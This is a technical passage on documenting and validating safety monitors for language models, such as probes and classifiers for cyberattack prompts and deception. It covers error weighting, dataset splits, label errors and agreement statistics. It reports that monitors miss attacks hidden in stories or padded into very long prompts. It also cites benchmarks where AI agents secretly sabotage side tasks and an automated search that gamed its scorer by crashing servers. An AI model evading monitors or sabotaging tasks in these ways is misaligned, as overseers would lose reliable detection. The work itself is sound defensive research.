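Which instrument is best can depend on how heavily each type of error is weighted. Kramár's group ranked 16 classifiers by a weighted error that gave missed attacks a weight of 5, false alarms on harmless security prompts 2, and false alarms on ordinary traffic 50. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, came first. In a similar ranking of 15 classifiers, the group gave missed attacks a weight of only 1 and reset the probes' thresholds to match. Flash came eighth, although its error rates were the same in both rankings.

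Most uses of an instrument fall into four groups.

| Use | Decision that follows | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking cases for human review | Which cases people read first | Share of real positives among the cases that reviewers have time to read, plus a random sample of the rest |
| Blocking | Whether the user gets an answer | Both error rates at the threshold, for each important kind of user, including people who try to evade the monitor |
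| Estimating how often a behaviour occurs | What rate a report gives | Error rates measured on a random sample from the same population |
| Training signal | Which outputs training reinforces | Tests of the trained model by people or instruments that played no part in the training |

An instrument that ranks inputs well may still be unfit for blocking, because a good ranking doesn't guarantee low error rates at the threshold. Blocking also gives attackers feedback, since a user who gets no answer can rephrase and try again. The probe that Kramár's group chose for further experiments missed 8.58% of short attack prompts but 42.46% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had hidden in stories.

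Nor does a good blocking monitor automatically give good estimates. Take a deception probe with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, and suppose that 100 of 10,000 transcripts are deceptive. The probe flags 80 of those and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones, or 5.75% of the total, which is nearly six times the true rate of 1%. An analyst who knows both error rates can correct for this:

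estimated rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate) = (5.75% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 1%

But if the false positive rate in this population is really 4%, the probe flags only 4.76% of the transcripts, and the same correction gives a negative estimate. An error of one percentage point might make little difference to a decision about blocking, but it makes this estimate useless.

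Developers may also have good reasons to tune a blocking monitor in ways that make it unsuitable for estimation. Anthropic gave the classifiers for Claude Fable 5 a larger "safety margin" than those for other models, deliberately setting them to block some benign and low-risk requests. The share of blocked requests would therefore overstate how often people ask for prohibited help.

Training is the most demanding use of an instrument, because it reinforces whatever raises the score, including outputs that exploit the instrument's mistakes. Kramár's group had a similar problem when they used AlphaEvolve to improve the instructions for writing disguised attacks. In AlphaEvolve, a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. The scoring program counted a missing response as a success, and AlphaEvolve sometimes made the attacks so long that they crashed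 the servers. The group then changed the program to count a missing response as a failure. Checking agreement with human labels before training would probably not reveal such a flaw. Chehbouni and colleagues cite a more suitable test, in which researchers trained a model on a judge's preferences and then had people assess that model's answers.

### Validity and the limits of revalidation

The psychologist Samuel Messick held that validity belongs to an interpretation of scores in a particular context and not to the test itself. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach later brought this tradition of measurement theory to machine learning. In *Position*, they and their co-authors conclude that developers must re-examine an instrument's validity whenever they use it in a new context.

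Anthropic, for example, treats a classifier's flag as sufficient reason to withhold an answer, but its usage policy states that a block does not by itself indicate a violation. A change of population can also make an instrument unsuitable, even if the decision stays the same. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives the example of judging a system for use in the UK by a US-centred definition of toxic speech.

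Messick also counted the consequences of using a test as part of its validity. Wallach and colleagues describe how a tool for suppressing demeaning text might censor advice when members of a targeted group ask for help writing about their own lives. The person deciding whether to use the tool needs to know this, whether it counts as an ethical problem or a measurement problem.

A practical objection is that nobody can revalidate an instrument for every use. Wallach and colleagues partly answer this by asking for stronger evidence where the stakes are high, but they admit that there is no definitive answer to what counts as "sufficiently valid". Skipping revalidation altogether is also a problem, and Chehbouni and colleagues find that people often treat a judge as validated by earlier studies and use it on new tasks without further tests.

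A reasonable compromise is to match the check to what has changed. If only the users are new, a developer can collect 200 harmless prompts from them and count the flags. Ten flags would give a false positive rate of 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 9%. This is too imprecise to estimate how often a rare behaviour occurs, but precise enough to detect a monitor that flags half of all prompts from security professionals. If the tool will be used for a new decision, such as blocking answers when it previously ranked cases for review, the developer needs the evidence listed for that use.

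### Out-of-scope uses

Mitchell and colleagues based the out-of-scope uses field partly on warning labels for food and toys. One of their examples rules out texts shorter than 100 tokens. Another restricts a classifier to black-and-white images and refers readers to a different one for colour images. Readers can check both conditions before using the tool. "Use with caution in high-stakes settings" is much less helpful, because readers can always decide that they are being cautious enough.

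It also helps to give the reason for an exclusion. The smile detector's card gives one for emotion detection (the labels record only how faces looked), so someone who wants to measure customer satisfaction from photographs can see that it applies to them too. For the linear probe that averages its token scores, the entries might be:

- Do not use on prompts longer than 10,000 tokens. The short attacks in the training data were below this length, and the probe missed 99.13% of attacks in very long prompts. Use Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier instead; it missed 6.06%.
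- Do not warn or suspend users because of a flag alone. The probe flagged 11.41% of short, harmless prompts about security. Have a person read the conversation first.
- Do not report the share of flagged prompts as the rate of attempted attacks. Label a random sample of traffic instead.
- Do not use the score as a training signal. All the test results come from a model that had not been trained against the probe.
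- Treat any use not listed under intended use as untested.

The last entry is necessary because authors can't foresee every use. For example, the card for Perspective's toxicity classifier doesn't list grading language models as either an approved or an excluded use.

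## Recording the data behind the instrument

The data entry should let readers compare the instrument's examples with the material they plan to use it on. If the linear probe's card described its data only as "cyberattack prompts and user traffic", a reader could not work out the 10,000-token limit proposed above.

### What to record for each dataset

A card should record the same basic facts about every dataset. The table gives these facts for the very long attack prompts that Kramár and colleagues used to test their Gemini probes.

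| Field | Entry for the very long attacks |
|---|---|
| Source | Short requests for help with attacks, padded with code from public repositories |
| Collection date | Not stated |
| Who or what generated it | Gemini recalled the repositories; the author of the requests is not stated |
| Responses written by the monitored model | None; the probes read only the prompt |
| Language and length | Language not stated; close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens |
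| Counts per class | 436 attacks after the removal of duplicates |
| Role | Test only, with one exception (the automated search described below) |

The source matters partly because some datasets are built from others. For example, *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) tests honesty probes on MASK, a benchmark that gives a model a motive to misstate facts. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) uses MASK to build 8,000 of the training examples in its own dataset, FIBS ("Falsehoods in Broad Settings"). Anyone who trains a probe on FIBS and then tests it on MASK is testing it on the source of some of its training data. The collection date matters for a similar reason, since a model released later may have trained on the test prompts.

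Whether the monitored model wrote the responses matters most for deception probes. Such a probe is supposed to detect something about a model while it writes, but developers often train it on activations from a model reading someone else's text. The FIBS examples are mostly of this kind. Other models wrote most of the false answers after being instructed to deceive, and the researchers then deleted that instruction from the transcript. Only two of the probed models wrote any of the 163,016 examples, contributing 3% and 0.7% of them. The probes nevertheless reached an AUROC of up to 0.987 on the models' own actions in SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which an AI agent secretly pursues a second task. Training on text the model didn't write therefore doesn't disqualify a probe, but a reader should know about it before relying on the probe in a new setting.

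A few percentiles are more useful than an average for describing length. FIBS transcripts have a median length of 568 tokens, a 99th percentile of 10,150 and a maximum of 190,011. About 4% of the transcripts are in a language other than English.

### The nine datasets behind the Gemini probes

Kramár's group measured nine kinds of error, each on its own dataset. "Validation" here means the data they used to set thresholds and choose among trained probes. Jailbreaks are changes to a prompt that help it get past a model's safeguards.

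| Examples | Error | Source | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | False alarm | User traffic, Gemini training data, synthetic prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short harmless security prompts | False alarm | Cybersecurity experts | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harmless multi-turn security conversations | False alarm | Synthetic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Very long ordinary prompts | False alarm | Coding requests from users, padded with code | No | No | Yes |
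| Short attacks | Miss | Cybersecurity experts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Multi-turn attacks | Miss | Synthetic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Very long attacks | Miss | Short attacks padded with code | No | No | Yes |
| Existing jailbreaks | Miss | Short test attacks altered by published methods | No | No | Yes |
| Automated red teaming | Miss | Short attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as stories | No | No | Yes |

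Five of the nine kinds have training data and only two have validation data. The last two kinds of miss and both kinds of very long prompt appear only in the test, so their results show how the probes perform on unfamiliar input. The group also made the splits differ for the kinds that appear in all three. The ordinary traffic for training came from one Google product, and the ordinary traffic for validation and testing came from another. None of the validation prompts involved coding, but all of the test prompts did. These differences make the test harder and more informative than a random split of one pool.

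The counts are less clear. Kramár and colleagues list 3,175 training examples: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks. The list has no separate row for harmless security prompts, although the group trained on two kinds of them. The test list has the same gap, but readers can fill it using the error rates. Every published false positive rate on harmless multi-turn conversations corresponds to a whole number of errors out of 61 (75.41%, for instance, is 46 of 61), and every miss rate on multi-turn attacks corresponds to a whole number out of 259. These totals add up to 320, the number listed for multi-turn attacks alone.

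The probe that the group selected for further experiments flagged 7 of the 61 harmless multi-turn conversations (11.48%), with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 22%. With 320 conversations instead of 61, the interval would have been less than half as wide. A card should give separate counts of positives and negatives for every dataset, so that readers don't have to work them out from decimals.

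### Short training inputs, long test inputs

Most of the probes were trained without any very long prompts. The table compares several of them with a probe that was trained on very long prompts, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Very long attacks missed | Very long ordinary prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of token scores | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
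| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, highest running score | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| MultiMax probe with 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Windowed attention probe (selected) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |

Averaging dilutes an attack in a long prompt, as in the ten-token example above. An attention probe uses a weighted average, with weights that depend on the activations, but the weights it learned from short prompts did not single out the attack well enough.

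The MultiMax probe has multiple heads, each a separate set of weights. It avoids dilution by keeping only the highest token score from each head and adding these scores up. A long harmless prompt therefore has many more chances to cause a false alarm than a short one. If each token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of passing the threshold, a prompt of 1,000 tokens would raise a false alarm 0.1% of the time and one of 900,000 tokens about 59% of the time. The selected probe is a compromise that computes weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest.

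Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much. A developer may reasonably change the design instead, as the group did. The card should then record that the training data were short and give the results on long inputs separately. The thresholds also came only from short prompts, so the table can't show how much of each failure is due to poor ranking and how much to a general shift in the scores.

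### Near-duplicates across splits

A test is too easy if it repeats the training data in a slightly different form. When Kramár's group checked their 2,147 very long attacks, they found that 1,711, about four in five, had been built from requests in the short training data. They removed these, leaving 436. If they had kept all 2,147, a probe that caught 98% of the repeated requests but only 60% of new ones would have appeared to catch about 90% of attacks.

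The group handled this well, but their documentation doesn't fully reflect it. The table of dataset sizes still counts all 2,147 attacks. The published miss rates, except those for the probe trained on long prompts, correspond to whole numbers of errors out of 231, so the test set was probably about that size.

The best protection against overlap between splits is to give every original request an identifier before making variants of it, and to keep all variants with that identifier in one split. Hollinsworth and colleagues did this for their validation data, which share no source prompt with the training data. Developers should then search for matches between splits, since two sources may contain the same request, and report how many they removed. The search has to compare the requests rather than the full prompts, because a prompt with only a short request looks almost entirely different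 from one with the same request inside 900,000 tokens of code.

The 17,108 jailbreak test prompts for the Gemini probes are altered versions of far fewer short attacks (the group lists 918 for testing). A probe that misses one version of an attack will often miss others, so a confidence interval that treats all 17,108 prompts as independent will be too narrow. Resampling the original attacks, each with all its variants, corrects this. Hollinsworth's group did the equivalent for AI agents by resampling whole episodes instead of single steps.

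### Choices made on the test set

Suppose a developer trains a probe on each of 20 layers, and each probe would catch 80% of deceptive transcripts in the long run. On a test set with 100 deceptive transcripts, chance alone will spread the results by several points. If the probes' errors are independent, the best layer will seem to catch about 87%. Probes on neighbouring layers make similar mistakes, so the overestimate is usually smaller, but the best layer's test score still overstates its accuracy. Choosing a threshold or random starting point by its test score causes the same problem.

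Kramár and colleagues avoided this by always using the layer halfway through the model and by picking the best of 100 starting points on validation data. In their results for one type of probe, picking the starting point on the test set instead would have lowered the reported weighted test error from 4.5% to 2.2% without improving the procedure.

They were less strict about the setup in which a probe passes uncertain prompts to a language model. They write that they chose its two thresholds using validation data, but also that the results come directly from trying a range of thresholds and plotting the test errors. They consider this acceptable because they varied only one parameter. The resulting bias is probably small compared with the wide error bars, but a card should state which account is right.

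AlphaEvolve, the automated search system, is a clearer case. The group let it use some long prompts as feedback in its search for better probe designs, although the table of splits reserves those prompts for testing. The resulting probe's 4.76% miss rate on very long attacks is therefore not a clean test on an unfamiliar kind of input. The design also did well on another model with datasets about truthfulness, ethics and news, but none of those datasets involves million-token prompts.

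In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth's group set each detector's threshold on the test data, at the score that only 1% of the harmless steps reached. The false positive rate is therefore 1% by construction and could be higher on new material. They also read their probes after asking the agent a question about its conduct. For BashArena, a benchmark of system administration tasks, they compared three questions on the test episodes and chose one that mentions a hidden side task. It raised AUROC by up to 0.12 over the more general question they used on SHADE-Arena. They publish the comparison, so readers can take this selection into account.

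A developer can check for this fault by listing every choice (layer, threshold, starting point, question, design) beside the data used to make it. If any of them used test data, the developer needs fresh test data. If none is available, it is better to split the test set in two by source, with one half for choices and the other for results, than to use all of it for both.

### Surface cues that differ between classes

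A surface cue is a feature, such as length, format or writing style, that differs between positives and negatives but isn't the target property. In the Gemini data, security experts supplied the short attacks and ordinary users supplied most of the everyday prompts, so a probe could do well by recognising that a prompt is about security. The experts also supplied harmless prompts, which help to detect this. The averaging linear probe flagged 1.05% of ordinary short prompts but 11.41% of harmless security prompts, which suggests that it responds partly to the subject.

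Synthetic positives easily introduce unintended cues. Tyagi and Heimersheim had GPT-4o mini write extra spam messages modelled on a few real ones. Doubling the positives raised AUROC by 0.026 on average for their five best probes, but multiplying them by 10 or 20 made the results worse. They suspect the probes began to learn GPT-4o mini's style. When they read the generated messages, they also found that some were very similar to one another.

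Developers can run a simple check of how well surface features alone predict the label. If 70% of deceptive answers but only 30% of honest ones are longer than 50 words, the rule "long means deceptive" has an AUROC of 0.70 without using any activations. They can run the same test with number of messages, punctuation or word counts, and report the highest AUROC on the card next to the probe's. A probe with an AUROC of 0.75 is much less impressive if answer length alone reaches 0.70.

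Hollinsworth and colleagues removed examples until the honest and deceptive examples in each part of FIBS had similar distributions of message count and answer length. They also used 39,250 fixed answers that are true in one conversation and false in another. For example, "Yes, I was being straight with you" is honest after a true statement and false after a lie, so the wording alone doesn't determine the label.

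One remaining difference is that two versions of Google's Gemma 3 27B wrote 47% of all the answers and most of the deceptive ones written under a hidden instruction. A probe might pick up traces of Gemma's style, which could be checked by leaving one generating model at a time out of training and testing on its answers. The good results on SHADE-Arena count against this explanation, since the agents there wrote their own text, but they don't show how much Gemma's style contributes elsewhere.

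### How many positive examples are enough

In work first presented at a 2025 workshop, Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes on as few as 1 to 10 positive examples. Hollinsworth's group trained theirs on up to 152,980 examples, half of them deceptive, and found that performance was still improving. The experiments were designed to answer different questions, although their titles and headline results seem to conflict.

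Tyagi and Heimersheim tested how to train probes when examples of misbehaviour are rare and examples of normal behaviour are plentiful. They compared training on equal numbers of positives and negatives with training on a few positives and many negatives (1,750 harmless emails for a spam probe, or 340 honest answers for an honesty probe). With 1 to 10 positives, the extra negatives raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were 0.000 and 0.007. The negatives don't outweigh the positives in a linear probe because training gives both classes the same total weight. With 5 positives and 1,750 negatives, each positive counts 350 times as much as each negative.

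This is good evidence for keeping plentiful negatives, but weaker evidence for the title's claim that a handful of positives makes a probe "reliable". The training and test examples in the main results came from the same dataset. When Tyagi and Heimersheim tried the spam probes on text messages, the extra negatives improved AUROC by only 0.012 and lowered the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate by about 3 percentage points. They call spam a relatively simple concept for a modern model, and conclude only that useful probes may be possible with very few positives.

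Hollinsworth's group set a harder task. They trained four types of probe on each of three models, using conversations, many of them built from question-and-answer datasets, and tested the probes on long records of agents using tools. Training on the full set instead of 39,000 examples improved AUROC in all 12 combinations of model and probe, and the confidence interval for the gain excluded zero in nine. But the gain was under 0.03 in 11 of them. The exception was a small neural network trained on activations from Kimi K3, which gained 0.175. Small gains can still be worth having near the top of the scale, where a rise from 0.98 to 0.99 halves the share of wrongly ordered pairs.

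The sizes of the training sets don't overlap, either. The smallest set in the FIBS experiment had 3,000 examples, about 1,500 of them deceptive, which is ten times the 150 positives at the top of Tyagi and Heimersheim's range. The probes also differ in size. A linear probe on one layer of Qwen3.5-397B, a model in the FIBS experiment, has 4,097 parameters, whereas the largest type that Hollinsworth's group trained on that model has over 7 million and can use more data. So a few positives may be enough to train a simple probe for familiar material, but when the material changes, a probe trained on tens of thousands of examples may still have room to improve.

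No single minimum number of positive examples would suit every card. A more useful entry gives the number of positives and the test results after training on all of them and on half. Positives should be counted by original source, so 10 real examples and 190 rewrites of them count as 10. If the result is much worse with half, more data would probably help. The tests should use the kind of material people will use the probe on, since a curve that levels off on emails is weak evidence that it would do so on text messages.

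A handful of positives is too few for testing. If a probe catches 10 out of 10 test positives, its true positive rate could still be as low as 69%, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval. Tyagi and Heimersheim used no validation set in their main experiments because real positives would be too scarce to hold any back. A developer with no positives to spare can still set a threshold and estimate the false positive rate from negatives alone, but would have to write "not measured" for the share of real cases that the probe misses.

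## Wrong labels and how they distort reported accuracy

When a monitor correctly flags a deceptive transcript that was mislabelled as honest, the test counts a false alarm. A larger test set doesn't help, because the share of wrong labels stays the same. Developers therefore have to record on the card how they obtained the reference labels and roughly how many are wrong.

### What to record about the labelling

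- Who labelled the examples: people or models, their expertise, and whether the same people or models labelled both the training and the test data.
- Instructions: the full text and its version. Hollinsworth's group, for example, added thirteen refinements to the rubric for checking FIBS labels, and some answers may get a different verdict under the new version.
- Labellers per example, and whether they worked independently.
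- Agreement: the counts behind any summary figure, for each important kind of example.
- Disputes: whether the developers took a majority vote, asked another labeller, or dropped the example.
- Error rate: the share of wrong labels in a random sample that somebody checked again, with a confidence interval.

*DECOR* (2026), a paper on auditing deception in language models, documents its labelling well. It builds on DeceptionBench, which had relied on a model judge for its labels. For *DECOR*, two experts in deception research independently labelled each of 600 scenarios, looking for invented facts, omitted risks and vague wording that hides a problem. They labelled the model's reasoning and its answer separately. For answers, they agreed on 95.8% of healthcare scenarios but only 78.3% of education scenarios, so someone planning to monitor a tutoring system can see that the education labels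 are less certain.

### The effect on measured error rates

Let a be the share of labelled positives that are really negative, and b the share of labelled negatives that are really positive. The labelled positives are then a mixture. The monitor flags the real positives among them at its true positive rate (TPR), and the real negatives at its false positive rate (FPR). The same reasoning applies to the labelled negatives, so:

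measured TPR = (1 − a) · TPR + a · FPR

measured FPR = (1 − b) · FPR + b · TPR

Machine-learning researchers know this as learning from mutually contaminated distributions, and *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (2019) sets out the same mixture.

If a monitor has a true TPR of 0.99 and a true FPR of 0.01, but 5% of the labels in each class are wrong, its measured TPR is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.941. Its measured FPR is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.059, so it appears to raise about six times as many false alarms as it really does. Among 1,000 labelled negatives, it flags 59 on average, of which 49.5 are real positives with the wrong label and only 9.5 are real false alarms.

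Even a perfect monitor would have a measured false positive rate of 5% on this test set. To show that a sensitive monitor has a false positive rate of 1%, a developer therefore needs b to be well below 1%.

Wrong labels affect AUROC more predictably. Under the same assumptions, the measured AUROC is (1 − a − b) · AUROC + (a + b)/2, so a perfect 1.0 is measured as 0.95 in this example. The formula is the same for every probe tested on these labels, so the probes' ranking doesn't change. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) makes a related point about training, that the classifier with the best AUROC on labels corrupted in this way also has the best AUROC on clean labels. Wrong labels therefore distort a comparison of two probes by AUROC less than they distort an error rate at a threshold.

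If a developer knows a and b, the formulas can be solved for the true rates:

FPR = ((1 − a) · measured FPR − b · measured TPR) / (1 − a − b)

In the example, this recovers the FPR of 1%. But the correction is very sensitive to b. If the developer believes that b is 4% instead of 5%, the formula gives an FPR of 2%, and with 6% the result is slightly negative. It is usually better to fix the labels than to correct for their errors.

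The shares of labelled positives and labelled negatives that are wrong, a and b, differ from the labeller's error rates because they also depend on how common deception is. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 transcripts are deceptive, and a careful labeller finds 90 of them and wrongly labels 1% of the 9,900 honest ones as deceptive. Of the 189 labelled positives, 99 are wrong, so a is 52%. Only 10 of the 9,811 labelled negatives are wrong, so b is 0.1%. The same good monitor now has a measured TPR of 48% and a measured FPR of 1.1%. A card could correctly describe this labeller as "99% accurate", but readers could not tell from that figure that about half the labelled positives were wrong. Medicine has the same problem when experts' readings serve as the reference standard. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* finds that unreliable readings make a test look less accurate than it is, by an amount that depends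 on how common the abnormality is.

### Errors that the monitor shares with its labels

The formulas assume that, within each true class, label errors are independent of the monitor's score. For example, deceptive transcripts mislabelled as honest should have the same distribution of scores as other deceptive transcripts. This assumption often fails because the labeller and the monitor can both miss a subtle lie. According to *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, independent errors commonly make a classifier look worse than it is, while strongly correlated errors can make it look better.

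*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a hypothetical example of how much correlated errors can inflate measured sensitivity. Of 100 infected patients, a new test detects 80 and the reference test detects 50. If the tests' errors are independent, the new test detects 40 of the 50 patients found by the reference test, and its measured sensitivity is correctly 80%. If the two tests' results have a correlation of 0.4 among infected patients, the new test detects 48 of those 50, and its measured sensitivity rises to 96%. Most of the patients whom the new test misses are left out of this calculation because the reference test missed them too.

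Correlated errors are especially likely when one model labels both the training data and the test data. Suppose a developer wants to detect false statements, but not misleading answers that are technically true. The training set and the test set each have 1,000 answers: 400 false, 100 misleading but true, and 500 plainly honest. The labelling model wrongly marks the 100 misleading answers as false in both sets. A probe trained on these labels learns to flag misleading answers too, and its measured TPR on the test set is 100%, with an FPR of zero. Its real FPR is 17%, because it flags 100 of the 600 true answers. A better probe that ignored the misleading answers would catch only 400 of the 500 labelled positives, so the developer would probably reject it.

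Random mistakes in training labels do not have this effect, because they contain no pattern for the probe to learn. The developer can avoid the effect by having people, or at least an unrelated model, label the test set.

The FIBS probes are partly exposed to this problem. Anthropic's models checked labels in several parts of the training data, labelled the agents' steps in the tests, and estimated the share of wrong training labels. The training labels concern false statements and the test labels concern steps towards a hidden task, so a mistake about one would not transfer directly to the other. The estimate of wrong training labels is more exposed, because it would miss errors that Anthropic's models all fail to notice.

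### Cohen's kappa and rare events

Raw agreement between labellers, which developers often report to support their labels, is misleading when positives are rare. Suppose two labellers each read the same 1,000 transcripts and each flag 5 as deceptive, with none in common. They agree on 990 transcripts, or 99%, but on none of the 10 that either of them flagged.

Cohen's kappa adjusts for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

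κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Each labeller here calls 99.5% of transcripts honest, so chance agreement is 0.995² + 0.005² = 0.99005. Observed agreement is 0.99, so kappa is (0.99 − 0.99005) / 0.00995, or about −0.005.

In this case, the low kappa is a fair warning. But kappa can also be low for labellers who did well on another dataset. If two labellers each recognise 95% of positives and wrongly flag 5% of negatives, with independent errors, their kappa is 0.81 when half the transcripts are deceptive and 0.14 when 1% are. Their skill and their raw agreement (90.5%) are the same in both cases. The lower kappa is partly justified, because 84% of each labeller's flags are wrong when only 1% of transcripts are deceptive. Still, readers can't compare kappas from datasets with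 different base rates or apply a fixed pass mark to them.

Statisticians have proposed replacing kappa with Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to base rates. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends AC1 when one outcome is much more common than the other. For rare misbehaviour, this is bad advice if AC1 is the only figure on the card, because the two labellers who never flagged the same transcript have an AC1 of 0.99. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* has a similar case, in which the observers agree on only one of the two outcomes. Kappa is negative in that case, while AC1 is very close to raw agreement.

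The card should give kappa alongside the number of transcripts that both labellers flagged, only the first flagged, only the second flagged, and neither flagged. Readers can then work out positive agreement, which is twice the number of shared flags divided by the total number of flags from both labellers. For the two labellers above, it is 0 out of 10. If they had shared four of their five flags, it would be 8 out of 10, and kappa would be 0.80. Negative agreement, calculated in the same way from the unflagged transcripts, is above 99% in both cases, so readers learn almost nothing from it.

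### Audits of published labels

The best-known audit, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), examined ten popular test sets of images, text and sound. An algorithm flagged examples whose labels were implausible given a trained model's predictions. Five crowdworkers then reviewed each flagged example, or a sample of them in the largest sets. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five confirmed it. The average error rate was at least 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10.12% for a collection of quick drawings. In the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, 2,916 of 50,000 labels were wrong.

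These rates are lower bounds, since nobody checked the examples that the algorithm did not flag. In ReImageNet, a more recent relabelling of ImageNet, 8.09% of 30,908 labels differ from the originals, according to *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026).

Northcutt and his co-authors also found a real case of models sharing the labels' errors. Correcting the labels did not change the models' overall ranking. But on the mislabelled images, larger models reproduced the wrong labels more often than smaller ones and scored worse against the corrected labels. The larger models had learned the dataset's systematic mistakes, which the original test labels counted as correct.

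Error rates in safety datasets can be much higher. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, audited part of Liars' Bench, a benchmark for lie detectors. In this part, a model answers multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. If it answers correctly under several harmless phrasings but wrongly under a harmful one, the benchmark treats the wrong answer as a possible lie. The labels therefore depend on the answer key. The audit used a model without the usual refusals to check the source questions. The model classified 20% as having a wrong answer in the key, 8% as ambiguous or having several correct answers, and 2% as having no correct answer. Manual spot-checks found a similarly high error rate.

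The group then ran a similar check on every sample from one model, Llama 3.3 70B. The checking model disagreed with 13% of the "honest" labels and 34% of the "lying" labels. If all these disagreements were label errors, and independent of the detector's score, a perfect lie detector would have a measured TPR of 66% and a measured FPR of 13%. These figures are rough, because the checking model makes mistakes and a faulty answer key doesn't always turn a lie into an honest answer. Cooney and colleagues are unsure how far the errors affect later results. They also audited another research group's version of the dataset, where the checking model flagged only one label as wrong and 15 questions as potentially ambiguous, so an error rate found in one version of a dataset can't be assumed for another.

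Error rates also differ between kinds of label. For *ATBench* (2026), a safety benchmark made of records of AI agents at work, five graduate students reviewed every record after automatic filtering. They changed the safe-or-unsafe verdict on only 5 records, but made 165 corrections to the finer labels for the source of the risk, the type of failure and the harm. The filtered labels could therefore be enough for a monitor that only separates safe from unsafe, but the human review would have been necessary for one that names the type of failure.

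For FIBS, Hollinsworth and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 use a published rubric to check a fresh random sample from each of the dataset's 28 families. Filtering had already removed more than half of the original 455,899 examples. They estimate that 0.74% of labels are wrong, with a 95% interval of 0.57% to 0.99%. The design is good, except that it relies on a single model as the final authority.

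### Re-checking a sample

A developer who can't review every example can check a sample, but the worst sample is one that includes only examples on which the instrument disagrees with the label. *Digital Guardians* (2025) tested how well GPT-4o and other tools detect hate speech in German newspaper comments. It compared GPT-4o's majority verdict with the existing labels and found 314 discrepancies among about 1,590 comments. Three people relabelled these without seeing the earlier verdicts, and agreed with GPT-4o in about 64% of cases. The relabelling alone would raise GPT-4o's agreement with the labels from about 80% to 93%. Many of the corrections were probably right, but nobody looked for comments on which GPT-4o and the old label were both wrong.

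A random sample avoids this if it is large enough. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) relabelled 20 random examples from each test set, with two people per example. That is enough to notice a badly broken dataset, but even if all 20 labels are right, the true error rate could be as high as 17%. In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, simple random sampling took a median of 1,539 checks to estimate ImageNet's error rate to within two percentage points. That method lets auditors look at the results as they go and stop at any time, whereas a sample size fixed in advance would need only about 750 checks.

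Missed positives are the hardest errors to find because they are a tiny share of a very large class. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes this problem for job postings labelled by AI. Even with 13% real positives, of which the labels missed 55%, a random sample of 250 postings would contain only about 18 misses. Deception is usually much rarer than 13%. The paper's solution is to sample labelled positives and labelled negatives separately, and to concentrate on the negatives most likely to be mislabelled. For a deception monitor, those might be transcripts labelled honest that a different tool flagged as suspicious.

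If a developer re-checks some groups of labels more heavily than others, the results have to be weighted by group size. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) audits the tasks of a cybersecurity benchmark and then re-checks 90 of its own 1,400 audit labels. Reviewers who did not see the original labels changed 2 of the 90, or 2.2%. But both errors were among 25 labels from a group of 149 tasks that the researchers had deliberately oversampled. Weighted by group size, the estimated error rate is (149/1,400) × (2/25) = 0.85%, or about 12 wrong labels. The other 65 checks found no errors, but that is still consistent with an error rate of about 5% among the remaining tasks.

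### When to keep disagreement

Some disagreements between labellers are mistakes that a second look can settle. Others arise because competent labellers read the example differently, and a majority vote discards that information. Chehbouni and colleagues cite a study in which people familiar with gang-related activity disagreed strongly with other labellers about the same data. Adding more labellers without that knowledge would have produced a clearer majority for the less informed view.

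Repeating the labelling helps to distinguish noise from missing context. When Hollinsworth's group gave Claude Haiku 5.5 exactly the same request again, it kept 95% to 97% of its labels for agents' steps, so noise alone changes a few percent of labels. When it also saw the full transcript, it kept only 52% of its labels on a set of hard cases. Most of these changes were to steps it had labelled undecidable from the step alone, which shows that it needed more context.

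Disagreement between judges can also reveal ambiguous instructions. In one SHADE-Arena scenario, about allocating money to charities, the judge marked steps in 10 of 25 honest episodes from one model as sabotage. Other judges often disagreed with such labels, and the rules for this scenario were ambiguous. The developers would have to rewrite the rules and label the steps again, because more votes wouldn't resolve the ambiguity.

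However, agreement between judges doesn't prove that the labeling instructions are sound. In BashArena, the instructions count deleting any firewall rule that drops traffic as weakening the firewall, even if the task itself planted that rule and it doesn't affect incoming traffic. Almost all the honest steps marked as sabotage in BashArena involve the firewall. Two further checks by language models reproduced at least 95% of these labels because the judges consistently applied the same flawed instructions.

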